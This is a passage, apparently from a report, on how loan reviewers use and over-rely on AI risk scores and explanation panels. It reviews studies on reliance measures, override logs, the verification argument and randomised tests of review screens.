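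*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with two ordinary displays of explanations and with no AI. The 199 participants relied on wrong AI advice significantly less with the forcing designs than with the ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more on average, so these designs may do less for the credit reviewers who need them most.

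Reviewers who decide before seeing the score can also rely on it too little. According to *From Evidence to Decision*, experts who decide first use the AI's advice less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Before hiding the score, a lender should therefore find out whether its model is more accurate than its reviewers on referred cases.

A lender can't completely hide the model's estimate from the reviewer. Ms Brandt's reviewer knows that the estimate for her is between 8% and 25%, because otherwise her case would not have come to a person. If an applicant asks for a review after an automatic refusal, the reviewer knows that the estimate was above 25%. Putting both kinds of case in one unlabelled queue would hide some of this information.

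If the extra step adds four minutes to each of 150 referred cases a day, it also adds ten hours of daily work, which would require between one and two more reviewers. The lender could instead ask reviewers for a provisional decision on a random fifth of the cases. That would take two hours a day and still show how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the score, but it would protect only those cases from over-reliance.

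*From Evidence to Decision* explores another approach, "evaluative AI", which need not make a recommendation. The person proposes a decision, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. If Ms Brandt's reviewer entered "approve", the screen would list her clean payment record as evidence for approval, and her card utilisation, debts and short time in the job as evidence against. This would suit a reviewer who already has a view, but they could read only the evidence that supports it.

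### What child-welfare screeners kept and rejected

Some of the most useful evidence about which panels to show comes from outside lending. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse need an investigation. Like many loan reviewers, these screeners know their field well, have little training in machine learning, and receive a risk score with each case. A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a report, including a minute or two of discussion before the decision.

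The county's model uses 461 facts to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. In a practice session, three teams made new decisions on old reports with the score in front of them. They tended to disregard the score when it disagreed with their own view. One team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score".

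Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays, which together made up a tool called Sibyl, and asked the screeners about each.

| Display | Screeners' concerns | Where they or county officials saw a use |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each fact to this score | Mostly wording and length | Live decisions, as the default view |
| A "sandbox" for changing facts and seeing the new score | People might read it as advice or as cause and effect | Supervisors' reviews of past decisions |
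| Similar past cases, with a timeline of each | Bias and self-fulfilling prophecies | Later investigation of unusual predictions |
| Overall importance of each fact in the model | Too much information during a case | Training |
| Distribution of each fact among past cases with the same score | Too much information during a case | Training, and finding gaps in services |

The screeners objected most strongly to the display of similar past cases. They said they are discouraged in their work from basing a decision on earlier cases that seem alike. The researchers left this display out of the decision tool and their formal test, so there are no figures on how much it would have helped.

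Thirteen screeners took part in that test, which used artificial data and real descriptions of past reports with the names changed. Across 73 case reviews, they marked the contributions as helpful in 91.8%, the distributions in 20.5% and the sandbox in 16.4%. They never marked the overall importance display as helpful. The contributions had an advantage because they opened by default. These figures measure only what screeners liked. Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether the screeners decided well, because the artificial data had no real outcomes.

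A lender should not simply copy the decision to leave out similar cases. In child welfare, the authorities help cause the outcome the model predicts, because a child is more likely to be removed from home after an investigation. A past removal therefore partly results from an earlier screening decision. A lender has much less influence over whether a borrower repays, so the screeners' objection applies fully to a lender's past refusals but less to its repayment records.

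Ms Brandt's reviewer also has at least twice as much time as a screening team. A reasonable layout would leave the contributions open, add a line or two of population context to each, and keep the similar cases closed until the reviewer asks for them. But people may use extra displays to confirm what they already believe, as Xuan and colleagues found. A reviewer leaning towards approval might open the similar cases only to look for borrowers who repaid.

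The screeners' complaints about wording apply more easily to lending. Data scientists call a contribution "positive" when it raises the score, but screeners see a higher score as bad. Zytek and colleagues used "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead. They showed only the ten largest contributions by default, merged facts that repeated each other, such as a child's age and age group, and replaced "has siblings: false" with "does not have siblings". They also suspected, but did not test, that listing risk factors or protective factors first could affect decisions. Side-by-side columns avoid having to choose an order, and they matched how the screeners already worked.

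Good wording did not help when a fact made no sense to the screeners. One screener saw that two missing parental birth dates had lowered a child's score and could not imagine how that was protective. The confusion arose even though the county used a simple linear model.

### A screen for the FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition for explainable credit models, using the home-equity records that IBM later used in its tutorial. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry from a group that included Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who argues against opaque models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) is the group's fuller account.

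The model sorts 23 facts into ten groups, called subscales, such as late payments or length of credit history. It works in two steps:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + points for each fact in group k)

r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, as in Ms Brandt's model. The model first estimates risk separately for each group, rₖ, using only that group's facts. It then weights the ten estimates and combines them into the final probability, r. No weight α can be negative, so a higher risk estimate in one group can never lower the applicant's overall risk. The model classified 73.8% of test cases correctly, about the same as the best boosted trees and neural networks in the comparison.

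The user enters the applicant's facts on the left of the screen. The ten groups appear in the middle, coloured from green to red, and the final probability is on the right. Clicking on a group opens its full calculation. Three shorter explanations follow: the four most important factors, a rule that summarises the model's behaviour, and a table of five similar past cases.

Grouping overlapping facts would help Ms Brandt's reviewer. The screen could show her debts and card utilisation as one bar of +1.08 that expands into +0.48 and +0.60. By contrast, the list of four factors in the FICO entry shows one demonstration applicant's average months in file as two separate factors, "48 or less" and "69 or less".

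In one example of a summary rule, the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people with an outside risk score of 63 or less and card balances of at least 73% of their limits. The rule describes the model's predictions, not how many of the 700 fell behind. If the software cannot find a rule that covers enough people, it shows an error message, which the designers suggest treating as a sign that the applicant is unusual.

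The table of similar cases shows what the model predicted for each person and what happened, an improvement on IBM's tutorial, which showed only predictions. In the published example, the model had rated all five people as bad risks, but one had paid on time. As in IBM's tutorial, though, the software searches only among people with the same prediction as the applicant. The closest case matches the applicant on every value visible in the example and may be the applicant's own record.

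FICO ranked the entry first in its own evaluation, but Chen, Lin and colleagues did not learn how FICO had judged the entries. The competition's organisers ran a separate evaluation, in which judges saw partial explanations of four cases and had to guess the model's predictions without being allowed to use the interactive screens. The prize therefore shows that specialists at a credit-scoring company liked the design, but no one tested whether loan officers make better decisions with it.

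### CredWise

CredWise, which Tiwari presented in September 2026, adds a lender's written policy to the evidence. It searches the policy for relevant sections and can answer questions about the loan portfolio from a database it cannot alter. The prototype keeps the model's output, the policy sections and the portfolio figures separate from the summary it writes for the reviewer. If Ms Brandt's lender had a rule about probation periods, her reviewer could read the rule itself and see that it was not part of the 18.2%.

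Tiwari tested the parts separately. The best search method ranked the correct policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. The software sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component and answered all six database questions correctly. The test of the complete package used one applicant and checked that every item was present, including seven contributions and two policy sections. These results show that the software could assemble the evidence, but no reviewer took part, so the tests did not measure how well people would use it.

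CredWise labels an applicant "predicted default" when the probability of default is 23% or more. In the test data, only 26% of the 22,091 loans from 2018 that received this label defaulted. A reviewer who saw the label without the probability could easily think that default was more likely than not. The package also includes the model's uncorrected probability next to the corrected one. A working screen should show only the corrected probability.

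### When the panels disagree

Explanations of the same score can contradict each other. Chen, Lin and colleagues give the example of a credit agency that praises a consumer for using little credit but also warns them about having fewer than five accounts. The consumer cannot tell whether to borrow more or less.

Some findings in Ms Brandt's panels seem to conflict but are compatible. The 12 past borrowers most similar to her defaulted somewhat more often than the model predicts for her, and the debts that count heavily against her are typical of people in new jobs. Marking such differences in red would waste the reviewer's time.

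The software could instead mark a conflict only when the model's estimate falls outside the 95% interval for similar borrowers. With 12 borrowers, at least 5 would have to default before the interval excluded the model's estimate of 18.2%. Even if the model were right, this many would default by chance for about one applicant in twenty. If none of the 12 had defaulted, the interval would still extend up to 24%, so the screen could never mark a conflict in Ms Brandt's favour. A lender that wants warnings in both directions needs many more similar borrowers, and the added ones will resemble her less.

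Marking a contradiction between the file and a document is more useful. If Ms Brandt's card statement shows a different limit from her bureau file, the reviewer can find out which is right. The screen should place such conflicts above all the panels, because correcting the entry may change every figure in them.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn the panels into a paragraph, which is quicker to read than three charts. The three models that Geng and colleagues tested were good at copying a ranking of facts but poor at working one out themselves. The only error in 3,000 copied answers changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months", which could matter a great deal to a reviewer.

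For the harder task, the language models received only the applicant's facts, the loan's outcome and the estimated probability. The table shows the average share of the true top four facts that the models named when given no examples and when given two.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
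|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would score 17% on average, so some of the answers were worse than chance. For the logistic regression, part of the reason may be that Geng and colleagues used a zero baseline, which can give a large contribution to a fact that barely varies from person to person.

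All three language models are now old, but a better one would have the same problem, because many different sets of weights could turn Ms Brandt's four facts into 18.2%. Without the weights and the baseline, no language model can establish which fact contributed most. Its answer would be a guess based on what usually matters in lending, and would sound reasonable whether or not it was right.

The lender should therefore calculate the contributions first and give them to the language model. Even then, the text may go beyond them. A summary of Ms Brandt's file could plausibly say "Her frequent job changes suggest an unstable income", although the file records only that she has been in her current job for five months. Geng and colleagues asked for ranked lists, so their near-perfect copying result does not cover free text, where a language model can also get the direction of an effect wrong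 or invent a cause.

Software can check that each fact and number in a summary matches the contributions and that "raised" and "lowered" are not swapped. Checking what a sentence implies is harder. Fixed sentences with blanks for the values, like those in the audit with fraud analysts, avoid this problem and are probably good enough for a model with four facts. If a lender wants freer text, it should put the summary below the chart so the reviewer can compare the two.

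### Workload and complacency

Reviewers can also lose the habit of checking. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. The participants oversaw an AI that had graded students' answers. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

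Most participants started by regrading everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said that the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. When they designed their own screens on paper, all four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on the important ones, such as by starting with the grades the AI was least certain about or collecting borderline fails in one place. Two groups left out an "accept" button for individual answers because it would encourage people to check every one.

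A lender already does some of this sorting when it refers only doubtful applications. A screen without an "accept" button would suit a supervisor who looks for mistakes among hundreds of automatic approvals and cannot read them all, but it would be wrong for Ms Brandt, who needs someone to decide her case. Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of the paper designs helped people find more errors.

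Bank staff worry more about reviewers who check too little. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) reported a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American bank professionals. Asked about the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, 34% named deference to the machine and 27% named misaligned incentives. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer connected the two, saying that staff whose employer rewards speed will probably approve whatever the AI produces. The survey measured opinions, and the article was mainly about AI agents that carry out whole tasks.

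Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the newspaper that people stop paying attention when they check a system every day and find nothing wrong. Loan referrals are different, since the model is unsure about all of them and many of the borrowers will default. But reviewers learn the outcome years later, if at all, so a careless month looks the same as a careful one. Checking for data errors is closer to what Hall described, because most files are correct.

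Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the article, recommends planting errors in the AI's output and recording how many reviewers find. A lender could do this with closed applications so that the false entries don't harm real applicants. Three planted cases a day would give about 60 a month. If reviewers caught 45 of them, the lender could estimate its detection rate at between 63% and 84%, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check a case, since high confidence with many missed errors is a sign of complacency.

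More checking can slow a review and lead to more mistakes. Hall gave the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. American Banker also quotes Coney's warning that people who try to stay constantly alert will tire and make more mistakes. If a lender adds panels, provisional decisions and planted errors to a twenty-minute review without allowing more time, reviewers may click through all of them.

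### The override log

The consultancy Deloitte warns that human oversight can become "ceremonial", and treats a falling override rate as one sign that a bank's controls are weakening, even if its model performs well. But the rate can also fall because the lender improved its model or corrected its data earlier. To distinguish these causes, the log has to record more than whether the reviewer agreed with the model. Suppose Ms Brandt's reviewer first leans towards refusal and then discovers one of two things.

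| Log entry | The card limit was out of date | She has a permanent contract |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's first estimate | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Correction to the file | Limit changed from €2,000 to €5,000 | None |
| Model's estimate at the decision | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| Final decision | Approve | Approve |
| Override | No | Yes |
| Reviewer's reason | Card statement shows the higher limit | Copy of the contract |

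In the first case, the corrected estimate is below the break-even point, so approval agrees with the model. A lender that counted only overrides would not recognize the reviewer for finding the error. The log should therefore keep the original and corrected estimates, the model version that produced them, and the panels the reviewer opened before deciding.

In the second case, if the reviewer types the reason into a notes box, the next version of the model will probably not be able to use it. If the screen has a field for contract type, and reviewers fill it in for every applicant they consider, including those they refuse, the lender can compare borrowers on permanent contracts with borrowers on probation and eventually add contract type to its model.

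## What it means for a reviewer's judgement to improve

A lender can use its override log to count how often reviewers depart from the model. To tell whether the reviewers' decisions are improving, the lender also needs to know how the loans turn out and which mistakes cost it the most.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 cases

Suppose a lender refers 1,000 cases, the model's recommendation is right in 800, and the lender knows how every loan would have turned out. One reviewer overrides the model 60 times, correcting 40 errors and making 20 correct recommendations wrong. A second reviewer overrides it 150 times on the same cases, correcting 60 errors and making 90 correct recommendations wrong.

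| Measure | 60 overrides | 150 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 82% | 77% |
| Override precision (share of overrides that are right) | 67% | 40% |
| Over-reliance (share of the model's 200 errors that the reviewer followed) | 80% | 70% |
| Under-reliance (share of the 800 correct recommendations that the reviewer overrode) | 2.5% | 11% |

Each override either corrects a wrong decision or reverses a right one, so overriding raises accuracy only if precision is above 50%. The second reviewer catches more of the model's errors and over-relies on it less, but still makes worse decisions than the model alone. A lender that aimed only to reduce over-reliance would reward the second reviewer despite those worse decisions.

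Complementary performance means that the reviewer and model together do better than either alone, so it also depends on how the reviewer does without the model. If the first reviewer would have been right in 76% of cases alone, the 82% reached with the model beats both that and the model's own 80%. If the reviewer would have been right in 83% alone, using the model has slightly reduced their accuracy.

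### Following the model on the wrong cases

A reviewer's final decision may match the model's recommendation without having been influenced by it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer that a person relied on advice if their first view already agreed with it. A provisional decision, recorded before the reviewer sees the recommendation, shows whether the reviewer already agreed or changed their decision to match. The first reviewer's 1,000 provisional decisions might look like this.

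| Provisional decision | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 680 | 80 |
| Reviewer wrong | 120 | 120 |

The reviewer and the model disagree in 200 cases. In the 120 where the model is right, the reviewer switches to its answer 100 times. In the 80 where the reviewer is right, they keep their answer 40 times and switch to the model's 40 times. The over-reliance figure of 80% in the first table therefore combines 40 cases in which the reviewer gave up a correct answer with 120 in which the reviewer and the model made the same mistake.

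Researchers have not settled how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing schemes. Ten studies compare only the final decision with the advice, ten also use the person's first decision, and two assess whether the technology's influence helps or harms. When someone starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under the first scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Rates of over-reliance from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

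Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the model. For this reviewer it is 140 out of 200, or 70%. They also split the reviewer's losses into two parts. A reviewer who always knew which side was right would follow the model in 60% of disagreements and make 880 correct decisions. One who followed it in 70% of disagreements, but chose the best cases, would make 860. This reviewer makes 820, so following the model too often loses 20 correct decisions and following it in the wrong cases loses another 40.

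The 880 is unattainable in lending because nobody can know in advance who will default. A realistic benchmark uses only the information available when the decision is made, and Guo and colleagues give methods for estimating one. They reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people had followed the AI too often. But nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would have achieved little.

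### What the errors cost

Accuracy gives equal weight to approving a borrower who defaults and refusing one who would have repaid. Suppose that at this lender, which makes smaller loans than Ms Brandt's, the first error costs €6,000 and the second costs €900 in lost profit.

If all 60 of the first reviewer's overrides turn refusals into approvals, the 40 correct ones earn the lender €36,000 and the 20 wrong ones lose it €120,000. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the lender is €84,000 worse off. If all 150 of the second reviewer's overrides turn approvals into refusals, the lender avoids 60 defaults, worth €360,000, and loses 90 good borrowers, worth €81,000. Accuracy falls to 77%, but the lender is €279,000 better off.

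The precision that an override needs therefore depends on its direction. Turning a refusal into an approval pays only if the reviewer is right more than 87% of the time (6,000 / 6,900), while turning an approval into a refusal pays if the reviewer is right more than 13% of the time. A lender should report the two separately, since a single precision figure could hide a large loss. The less expensive error for the lender is denying a loan to someone who would have repaid it, but the €900 assigned to that error excludes the cost to the applicant.

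Even with the right costs, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical details and identical recommendations. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the model was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no reviewer could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the reviewer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the person or the model.

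Ms Brandt's case has the same problem in a stronger form. A lender that refused 100 applicants with her 18.2% risk would be "wrong" about the 82 or so who would have repaid, but it would save about €138 per applicant. Her lender can only judge such a policy by adding up gains and losses over many cases.

### Trust, confidence and understanding

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Someone may distrust a model but follow it for lack of time, or trust it because it usually agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies also collected opinions, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, and they conclude that these opinions do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

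Reviewers can feel better informed without judging better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers. Adding an explanation raised people's confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale when the answer was correct, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. A lender that asked only whether its reviewers felt better informed would have counted both increases as improvements.

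A reviewer may correctly explain why Ms Brandt's score is 18.2% and still make the same decision as before. That understanding may matter for the explanation the lender owes her, but it doesn't improve the decision.

### The value of information

Decision theory offers a stricter test of what belongs on a screen. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result when someone uses it as well as possible.

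Take the question about Ms Brandt's contract. Suppose that among applicants with an estimated default risk of 18.2%, 60% have permanent contracts and default at a rate of 12%, while 40% are on probation and default at a rate of 27.5%. The break-even rate is 16.7%, so a lender that doesn't ask about contracts does best to refuse everyone, and earns nothing. If it asks, it can lend to those with permanent contracts, at an expected profit of €420 each. The answer is worth 0.6 × €420, or €252 per applicant, before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time. If the two default rates were 17% and 20% instead, both would be above break-even, so the lender would refuse everyone either way and the answer would be worth nothing.

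Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, extend this to what new information would add to decisions people already make:

added value = R(D, V) − R(D)

R is the best average result anyone could achieve from the information in brackets, D is the person's decisions and V is the new information. A lender can estimate the formula's value by predicting outcomes from its reviewers' decisions alone, then from the decisions plus V, and comparing the profit from acting on each prediction. With the roles of D and V reversed, the formula measures whether reviewers know anything that the model does not. If that value is close to zero, no arrangement of panels will produce complementary performance.

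This also affects the choice of model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a model meant to assist people should be judged by the value of its output combined with what they know, which its accuracy alone may not reflect. A slightly less accurate model that draws on bank transactions may help an experienced reviewer more than one that repeats what the reviewer already sees in the bureau file.

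### The verification argument

Fok and Weld offer a general reason why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person and a model together can beat the model alone only if the person can tell some of its wrong recommendations from its right ones.
2. An explanation helps with this only if it lets the person check the recommendation with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.
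3. Feature contributions show what the model used and how strongly, and leave open whether its answer is right.
4. Contributions alone therefore rarely help.

Their model case is a maze. If an AI draws a path out, anyone can check it in seconds. The check can only confirm that the maze has an exit, because a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none.

Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier studies, one of them on lending. In 21, the explanation did not let the person check the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did not beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow checking, and the team beat both. In the other three, the team did well, but it was unclear whether the explanations were responsible. This pattern is weaker evidence for checkable explanations than it looks, because the five successes involved mazes and questions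 with findable answers. The kind of task may therefore explain the result as well as the kind of explanation.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 2 is where the argument is open to attack, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, attack it directly. They prove that an explanation calculated from the file and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both:

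R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

If explanations help real people, it must be because they fail to use everything in the file. An explanation can fix this by drawing their attention to the right entry, even though it doesn't verify anything.

For credit, this objection succeeds in a limited way.

The bar for Ms Brandt's card utilisation cannot show whether she will repay, but it can prompt the reviewer to check her card statement. The reviewer uses the statement, not the bar, for verification, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim about contributions alone.

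### When the reasons contradict the file

Explanations work best as a check when they contradict the applicant's file. If a screen lists "recent missed payments" and Ms Brandt's file has none, the reviewer has caught a mistake without predicting anything.

The recommendation may still be right despite the mistake, a trap that Fok and Weld call "right for the wrong reason". Correcting Ms Brandt's card limit would reverse the recommendation. But if her employer's letter shows six months in the job instead of five, her log-odds fall by only 0.01 and the recommendation stands. The reviewer has to rerun the model with the corrected value to find out whether the recommendation changes.

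Reasons can also contradict one another, at least in written summaries. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 69.7% of those with contradictory ones. The other nine explanations were wrong without contradicting themselves, so a consistent summary does not show that a recommendation is sound.

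### Whether precedents and population data escape the argument

A similar past case can include a repayment outcome the reviewer did not know, which feature contributions do not provide. In a medical example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that similar cases carried more information about the right decision than SHAP or LIME did, though far less than the patient's own data. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues did best when the cases they saw showed that the model had been wrong about similar people. A reviewer can use such cases to check the model's accuracy for borrowers like the applicant, although a dozen borrowers provide only weak evidence of it. The cases cannot show whether the recommendation for the applicant herself is correct.

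Default rates by score band test the model against the outcomes of many people, whereas a percentile doesn't test it at all. A reviewer can use these rates to judge how far to rely on the model in general. The 2024 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues gives some support for this. It included a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people who saw the model's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a map of the words it had used.

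Fok and Weld point out that a reviewer who goes only by general reliability will make the same choice in every case, always the model or always the person, so the pair can never beat the better of the two. To outperform both, the reviewer needs information specific to Ms Brandt, such as her contract.

### What a fair test needs

Two studies of the same three professional fraud analysts show how much a test's design can affect its results. The analysts reviewed card payments whose risk scores fell in a middle band, much like Ms Brandt's. In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), explanations appeared to restore much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw only a score. But half the payments were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and all errors counted equally.

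In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier experiment with the real fraud rate and 500 payments in each condition. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the purchase and the cost of a wrongly blocked purchase at 0.8 times its value. They also added two placebo explanations of the score, which used random or irrelevant facts.

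| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost through errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP contributions | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter contributions | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME contributions | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| With random facts | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
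| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce losses, because it mostly prevented the cheaper kind of error. None of the real explanations improved on the score alone. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the largest losses. Analysts nevertheless felt sure of their decisions more often with real explanations, in 27–36% of cases compared with 24% for the score alone. There were only three analysts, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences.

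To isolate what the panels add, a lender testing its own screen would need a condition in which reviewers see the score without the panels, as here. It would also need to measure how the model performs alone, which none of these seven conditions did. Without that comparison, the lender could mistake a panel that only leads reviewers to copy a more accurate model for one that improves their judgement.

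The model must also make mistakes at its normal rate. Chen and colleagues' income model was right 81% of the time on new data, but only 62.5% of the time on the cases they selected for participants. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a model's errors and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct recommendations. This reviewer would raise accuracy from 62.5% to 67.5% on the selected cases, but lower it from 81% to about 79% at the normal error rate.

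Trained reviewers are rare in this research. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Several used loan approval, but others used invented tasks such as recommending medicine for aliens. Such tasks are easy to control, but the results may not carry over to real decisions. People also check an AI's advice more carefully when a right answer is worth the effort, but a crowd worker judging an old file risks only a small bonus and cannot telephone the applicant.

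### Testing with missing outcomes

Observed outcomes are the hardest requirement to meet because of the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can partly get around this. For example, a lender could randomly assign 2,000 referred cases to two versions of its screen.

| | Score only | Score and panels |
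|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 380 |

Random assignment makes the number of people who would default, T, about the same in both groups. The wrong decisions in each group are the defaulters reviewers approved plus the good borrowers they refused. With the score only, that is 60 + (460 − T), or 520 − T. With the panels, it is 50 + (430 − T), or 480 − T. The lender doesn't know T, so it can't calculate either error rate, but T cancels out of the difference, which is 40 fewer wrong decisions with the panels. Preventing 10 defaults at €6,000 each and 30 lost borrowers at €900 each saved €87,000.

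Chance could still explain this result, because the 95% interval runs from 93 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 to 13 more. With 4,000 cases in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 66 fewer to 14 fewer. The method also assumes that the screen affects repayment only through the decision to lend. If reviewers who saw the panels also offered smaller loans, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

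The model alone is harder to assess, because it would approve some people whom reviewers in both groups refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only upper and lower bounds on its performance, but these can be narrow enough to be useful. They applied the method to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the tool from about 70% to 75% but did not significantly improve the decisions. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

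A lender would have to wait longer than a court to learn whether judgement had improved. Ms Brandt's loan runs for four years, so a trial of the review screen that counted only defaults in the first twelve months would miss any benefit or harm that appeared later.

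## What controlled experiments have found

Most experiments use cases with known answers, which participants can judge in less than an hour, instead of waiting to see whether loans are repaid. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's prediction helps people considerably but that explaining the prediction adds very little.

### Twenty-seven articles combined

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, giving more weight to more precise results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people chose between right and wrong answers. Some received an AI prediction with an explanation, and a comparison group received only the prediction or no help.

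Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one can affect results in the next. This rule excludes designs like the one Chen and colleagues used, in which participants did better with similar past cases. Haag also excluded tests in which people were asked to guess what the model would predict.

The experiments used tasks of different difficulty, so Haag measured every effect in standard deviations:

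effect = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores

The last column of the table converts the effects into percentage points of accuracy, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% interval | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | +7.8 |
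| Prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | +1.4 |
| Prediction only, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | +0.8 |

An effect of 0.52 means that the average person with an explained prediction did better than about 70% of people without help. That person did better than about 54% of people who saw only the prediction. If the advantage over seeing only the prediction carried over to a lender, explanations would lead to about 14 more correct decisions in every 1,000 referred cases.

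Neither comparison includes the model working alone, so people with explained predictions may still do worse than the model.

Haag rated the experiments with a checklist from medical research, which asks, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Seventeen experiments had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. The estimated benefit of adding an explanation was 0.05 in the low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the four high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The benefit over no help does not depend on weak studies, since it was 0.62 in the low-risk experiments and 0.52 overall.

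The low-risk result does not rule out a small benefit from explanations. Its interval extends to 0.14, or about two points of accuracy, which could be worth having if the panels take little effort to build and read.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Relative to a prediction alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature contributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual versions of the case. Only the first is significantly different from zero, but this doesn't show that feature contributions work better than similar cases. The interval for similar cases runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so their true effect could easily be the larger one, and the differences between the three types are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49). Haag did not examine population comparisons.

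The results behind these averages vary widely. In the comparison with no help, chance alone could not explain about 86% of the variation between results. In the comparison with a bare prediction, the figure was 50%, and most of that came from five of the 68 results. Haag suspects that an explanation has to suit the task, but most studies did not report enough to test the obvious alternatives, such as the model's accuracy or participants' knowledge of AI. The meta-analysis also counts only correct answers, so it would not capture other benefits of a panel, such as saving a reviewer ten minutes or helping her explain a refusal to Ms Brandt.

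### Loan decisions by members of the public

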